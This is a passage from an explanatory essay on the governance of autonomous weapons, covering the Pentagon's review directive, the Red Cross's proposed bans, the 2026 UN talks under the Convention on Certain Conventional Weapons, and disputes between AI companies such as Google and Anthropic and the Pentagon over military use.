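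The exclusion depends on who uses the system and for what, not on how dangerous it is. A company that sells the same software to an army and a police force may still have to meet the Act's requirements for the police version.

### The Pentagon's review of new weapons

The American directive on autonomous weapons allows them but requires "appropriate levels of human judgment". American officials told UN talks in 2018 that no single level is appropriate for every weapon. On a warship, it might be enough for the captain to decide when to switch a gun to automatic. An officer who sends munitions to search for vehicles near a town might also have to choose the streets and the time.

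This flexibility lets one directive cover very different weapons, but outsiders can't easily tell when a commander has broken it. *The End of the Loop*, by DiNapoli (2026), argues for "meaningful human control" of the department's AI instead. That standard would be more demanding, though people also disagree about exactly what it requires.

Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must review and approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins, and a similar group must do so again before troops receive it. They check, among other things, that the weapon will stay within the time and area its commander has set. According to the Congressional Research Service (2024), trained operators must also find its controls "readily understandable". The January 2023 edition of the directive also created a working group to prepare the reviews. Paul Scharre welcomed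 the process this set up in an annotated copy of the directive published by CNAS (2023), an American think tank.

The directive exempts some weapons from senior review, such as a gun that defends a crewed ship or a base against incoming missiles, as long as it attacks only objects and an operator supervises it. A munition that searches a valley for a certain model of tank needs the review. The directive thus treats weapons differently according to their purpose and how predictable their setting is, and relies on named officials to answer for them. But the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review when there is an urgent military need, which is when pressure to use an untested weapon would be greatest.

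The directive also leaves a gap because it covers only weapons. Its review does not apply to a targeting aid that draws up a list of names, even if officers approve nearly every name.

The directive seems to have survived the Pentagon's recent push to use more AI. The law professor Aurel Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by AWS*, still cites the 2023 edition. The armed forces revised their targeting doctrine in April 2026, but that is a separate document. Any administration can rewrite either one without asking Congress.

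### What the Red Cross would ban

According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of war, wants a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people. The treaty would also restrict the development and use of all other autonomous weapons.

The ban on unpredictable weapons applies the predictability criterion, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) derives the ban from existing law. An attack is unlawful if the attacker cannot limit its effects as the law requires, and an officer who cannot foresee what her weapon will hit cannot limit its effects. In a working paper for the UN talks, the ICRC (2026) supported a draft clause that would prohibit using autonomous weapons in such cases, and another requiring their operation to be predictable,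 reliable, traceable and explainable.

The ban on targeting people is based mainly on a weapon's purpose. It would rule out a sentry gun that shoots at whoever approaches and the hypothetical swarm in Defense One that searches a building for armed men, even if the swarm killed fewer civilians than artillery would. Someone who judges weapons only by their measured performance should therefore reject this ban. Others might still accept it for practical reasons, because whether a person is a lawful target often depends on facts that sensors cannot detect.

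For the remaining weapons, the ICRC proposes limiting targets to "military objectives by nature". Under the law of war, a tank is a military objective by nature, while a bridge may become a target because of its location, and a farmhouse because fighters are using it. The farmhouse looks the same after the fighters leave, so a machine that only recognises farmhouses could not detect when to stop attacking them. A tank usually remains a military objective, although Sparrow's example of the old tank in a playground shows that there are exceptions. The ICRC has therefore also called for limits on where an autonomous weapon may operate, for how long and on what scale, and for people to be able to supervise it and switch it off in time.

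Under this proposal, a navy could keep a missile-defence gun and an air force could keep munitions that destroy radars, but neither could use such weapons against infantry. That would be a real loss for an army that expects its infantry to be outnumbered, which helps to explain why some governments resist the proposal.

### What states agreed in September

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. This 1980 agreement has 128 parties and already restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so one government can block what all the others want. From 2024 to 2026 a group of government experts met formally for 30 days to work on a text, and on 4 September 2026 it agreed on "a set of elements of an instrument". "Instrument" is a deliberately neutral word that could mean a treaty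 or a set of guidelines.

At a meeting the following week, the Dutch chairman said the elements define the weapons, affirm that the law of war applies to them, and require control and human judgment, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He also listed measures to reduce risks and hold people responsible. The elements have no legal force.

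The definition covers a combination of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and attack a target, killing someone, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". According to a statement by the chairman in a United Nations transcript, the experts understood this to exclude a weapon if the people planning the attack have picked out a specific group of targets, such as a particular formation. A weapon is included if the planners specify only a class of targets and the machine decides which members to attack. This closely matches the Pentagon's distinction between choosing a column of tanks and choosing a type of tank.

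He also said that the definition does not depend on what a weapon was designed to do or on its main function, because the experts had considered proposals of that kind and not adopted them. The definition depends on what the system can do, so the purpose criterion, which separates cars from weapons most clearly, does not affect which weapons the text covers. A practical reason to leave purpose out is that a manufacturer could describe almost any weapon as defensive, and an inspector cannot check what its designers intended.

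A definition based on capability can also cover too much. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Sari considers a network in which one sensor spots a possible target, a computer elsewhere confirms it and a third machine fires. The machines' roles may change from minute to minute. Earlier drafts counted only parts that were "functionally integrated" with the weapon, which would have excluded a weather station whose data is useful to a missile battery but not essential. Under the final wording, the parts need only be "operating together". Sari thinks states might therefore have to legally review equipment that is not itself a weapon, and he doubts they intended this. The chairman maintained that the new wording means the same as the old.

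The rule on human control is also a compromise. At the March session, the American delegation refused to accept the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, according to Varella (2026) in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*. In September, the American and Turkish delegates both referred to "control and human judgment", a phrase that requires only the judgment to be human. The Italian delegate said that people can exercise control directly or indirectly, while the Turkish delegate stated for the record that the phrase creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control. Under the Turkish reading, a government that believed it was already obeying the law of war would not have to change anything.

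Human Rights Watch reports in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that states removed references to design and development, ethics, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability that had appeared in earlier drafts. They also narrowed the scope from all international law to the law of war. Human Rights Watch blames "certain states, including Russia and the United States". The chairman says the final text still requires people to be able to understand how a weapon will be used and what effects to expect, so part of the predictability requirement remains, in weaker wording.

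The loss of design and development may matter most. The UN's rules for cars mainly govern how engineers build and test them, since a passenger has little influence over how a car drives. The makers of an autonomous weapon also settle much of its behaviour before an officer sees it. If a treaty covered only use, the officer would be responsible for finding a fault that the makers could have removed.

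### The November conference

Supporters of a treaty hoped that the convention's Review Conference, from 16 to 20 November 2026, would start formal negotiations based on these elements. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed 25 days of talks and a draft protocol in 2027. A protocol is a binding addition to the convention. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, suggested a slower plan, with 15 days of negotiations in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

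The conference ran into the early hours of 21 November and agreed to less than either proposal. The experts will spend 2027 and 2028 developing an instrument and then recommend its legal form. The conference president, Julien Thöni, said some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", so the states settled on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity.

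Support for binding rules had grown quickly during the year. Varella counted just over 40 states in favour of negotiations when the March session began and more than 70 when it ended. In September Human Rights Watch counted 76, of which 70 were parties to the convention and so had a say in the decision. Halfway through the November conference, the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). In October a UN General Assembly committee had also approved a resolution calling for negotiations, with 163 states in favour. That is more states than the convention has parties, but a government risks little by voting for a resolution and is not bound by it.

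### Why they disagree

Austria, one of the leading supporters of a treaty, fears that without common rules each country will interpret existing law in its own way. One army might think it lawful to send a munition after any truck with a hot engine, while another would require a person to confirm each truck, and both would claim to respect distinction. The Austrian delegate also argued that more discussion without a mandate to negotiate would resolve nothing, since the experts had been discussing the same issues for ten years. Brazil's ambassador complained that technology was moving faster than diplomacy, according to a Reuters report relayed by the Afghan news agency Khaama Press. According to Anews, the UN human rights office warned that armed groups and criminals could increasingly obtain weapons that target people unless states prohibit them. Russell and the signatories of the 2015 open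 letter share this worry about cheap copies.

Russia says that the law of war already applies in full to weapons that use AI. Its delegate said in September that he saw no convincing argument for further restrictions and that the weapons could reduce the harm war does to civilians. He accepted that human control is important but wanted each state to decide what form it takes. The Ukrainian site LB.ua, citing the Guardian, reported that Russia held up the talks at the November conference to prevent tighter limits.

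Like Russia, the United States opposes binding rules, although it spoke more warmly of the September text. Both countries prefer national guidelines, according to *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*, a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times. The American delegate said the experts needed more time to work out how existing rules apply and when a state should review a modified weapon again, and suggested that governments voluntarily tell one another how they comply. In an earlier paper for the talks, American officials had argued that autonomy could help protect civilians, so both countries use a version of Arkin's argument.

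UN General Assembly resolution 80/57 recognises that new technologies could help to protect civilians in some circumstances. That possibility is a reason to permit weapons that reduce harm to civilians, but it does not show why states should avoid binding rules altogether. The Red Cross's proposed treaty would still allow many autonomous weapons. A government that promises never to use weapons whose effects it cannot limit would give up little by signing a ban on them.

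Opponents of a treaty have better arguments than the claim that existing law is enough. A treaty would bind only the states that honour it, and those states cannot easily check what software an enemy has loaded onto its drones. A rule written in 2028 might also forbid weapons that later prove safer than soldiers. India, which did not reject the elements, asked that rules not hold back legitimate research or stigmatise new technology, and said that states face different security situations. These concerns could justify adding review dates or narrow definitions to a treaty, as well as refusing to sign one.

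In September, China's delegate welcomed the elements and asked for a mandate that everyone could accept. In a 2022 paper for the talks, China had proposed banning only "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it defined by five features. Such a weapon would be lethal, act without human intervention throughout its task, be impossible to stop, kill indiscriminately, and be able to learn in ways that exceed human expectations. On a strict reading, the ban would apply only to weapons with all five features, so an army could escape it by fitting an off switch. The proposal uses reversibility and predictability as criteria, but it would cover hardly any weapon that a sensible army would want.

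Supporters could take the issue to the General Assembly, where no single state has a veto. Campaigners against landmines and cluster munitions left this convention's consensus process when it produced too little for them. They got strong treaties, but the United States, Russia and China joined neither. South Korea and India warned against splitting the work between forums, and so did South Africa, which wants negotiations. A treaty without the main producers might still stigmatise the weapons, as Walsh hopes, but it would not directly limit the arsenals that worry its supporters most.

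### Human control over nuclear launch

The clearest international agreement to keep a decision under human control concerns nuclear weapons. At a meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use them. They did not need to agree on what an autonomous weapon is or how accurate a machine would have to be, because the case for human control rests on the scale of the harm and the fact that it cannot be reversed.

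The statement is only a political commitment, and Russia did not join it. It also does not cover the steps before the decision. A president who keeps the final say could still have only four minutes to respond to a software-generated warning, with little evidence from outside the system. America's 2022 nuclear policy review went further and committed the country to keeping a person in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decision. This covers part of what Petrov did in 1983.

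### Google's pledge

Companies have also set limits, partly because their employees demanded them. In 2018 thousands of Google's employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone video. Google decided not to renew its contract and published a list of AI uses it would not pursue. The list included weapons and other technologies "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people". Google said it would still work with armed forces in other areas, such as cybersecurity and search and rescue.

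The pledge relied on purpose alone. Google would have refused to build even a very accurate weapon, while its sister company Waymo was developing cars that might kill someone by accident. The pledge was hard to apply to software that labels vehicles in drone video, which does not injure anyone but can help someone else to do so. The/words "directly facilitate" left room to argue about how close the connection had to be.

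In February 2025 Google removed the list. Demis Hassabis, who heads its AI laboratory, and James Manyika, a senior executive, wrote in a blog post that countries were competing for leadership in AI, that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments with democratic values should work together on AI that supports national security. In its new principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for international law and human rights, and commits to projects whose likely benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks. Google now weighs benefits against harms instead of ruling out projects by their purpose, so it could build a weapon if it judged the benefits large enough.

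### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

A more serious dispute arose early in 2026 over Anthropic's terms of use for its AI model, Claude. The terms prohibited its use for mass surveillance of people in the United States and for fully autonomous weapons that operate without human oversight. The Pentagon wanted to be able to use the model for all lawful purposes and pressed Anthropic to change the terms.

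Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that today's most advanced AI systems are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons", as Varella reports. He added that the oversight needed to protect civilians and troops does not yet exist. He therefore objected on grounds of measured performance and human control, whereas Google had objected to the purpose of the technology. In the same statement he accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day become critical to national defence and offered to help make them more reliable.

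The Pentagon said it did not want to use AI for autonomous weapons without human involvement, or for illegal surveillance of Americans. It objected to a supplier deciding what the armed forces may lawfully do. Commanders answer to elected leaders, and could discover mid-operation that a contractor's terms forbade what they had planned. This is a reasonable concern about who makes decisions in a democracy, and it applies whether a company's limits are sensible or foolish. But a lawful use can still be reckless, so the concern does not answer Amodei's claim about reliability.

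When Anthropic refused, the government labelled it a "supply chain risk", a designation that can shut a company out of defence work. Anthropic challenged this in court in March 2026. Later that month a federal judge in San Francisco blocked the measures while the case continued, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation under another law. Neither ruling was a final decision on whether the government had acted lawfully. Meanwhile, the armed forces kept using Claude in the war against Iran, according to Varella.

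Within hours of the designation, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. According to Varella, the reported wording bars the company's AI from independently directing autonomous weapons "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". It is unclear when, if ever, department policy would require human control, because the Pentagon's directive refers to appropriate human judgment and allows weapons that select and attack targets on their own. The Pentagon could also rewrite that policy without renegotiating the contract.

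Varella quotes five scholars of military AI who argue that companies cannot be the last defence against unreasonable demands from governments. The two disputes support their argument. Other contractors took over the work on Maven after Google left, and the Pentagon found another supplier on the day it broke with Anthropic. A company can keep its own software out of a weapon, but the army can buy similar software from another company as long as the law permits the weapon.
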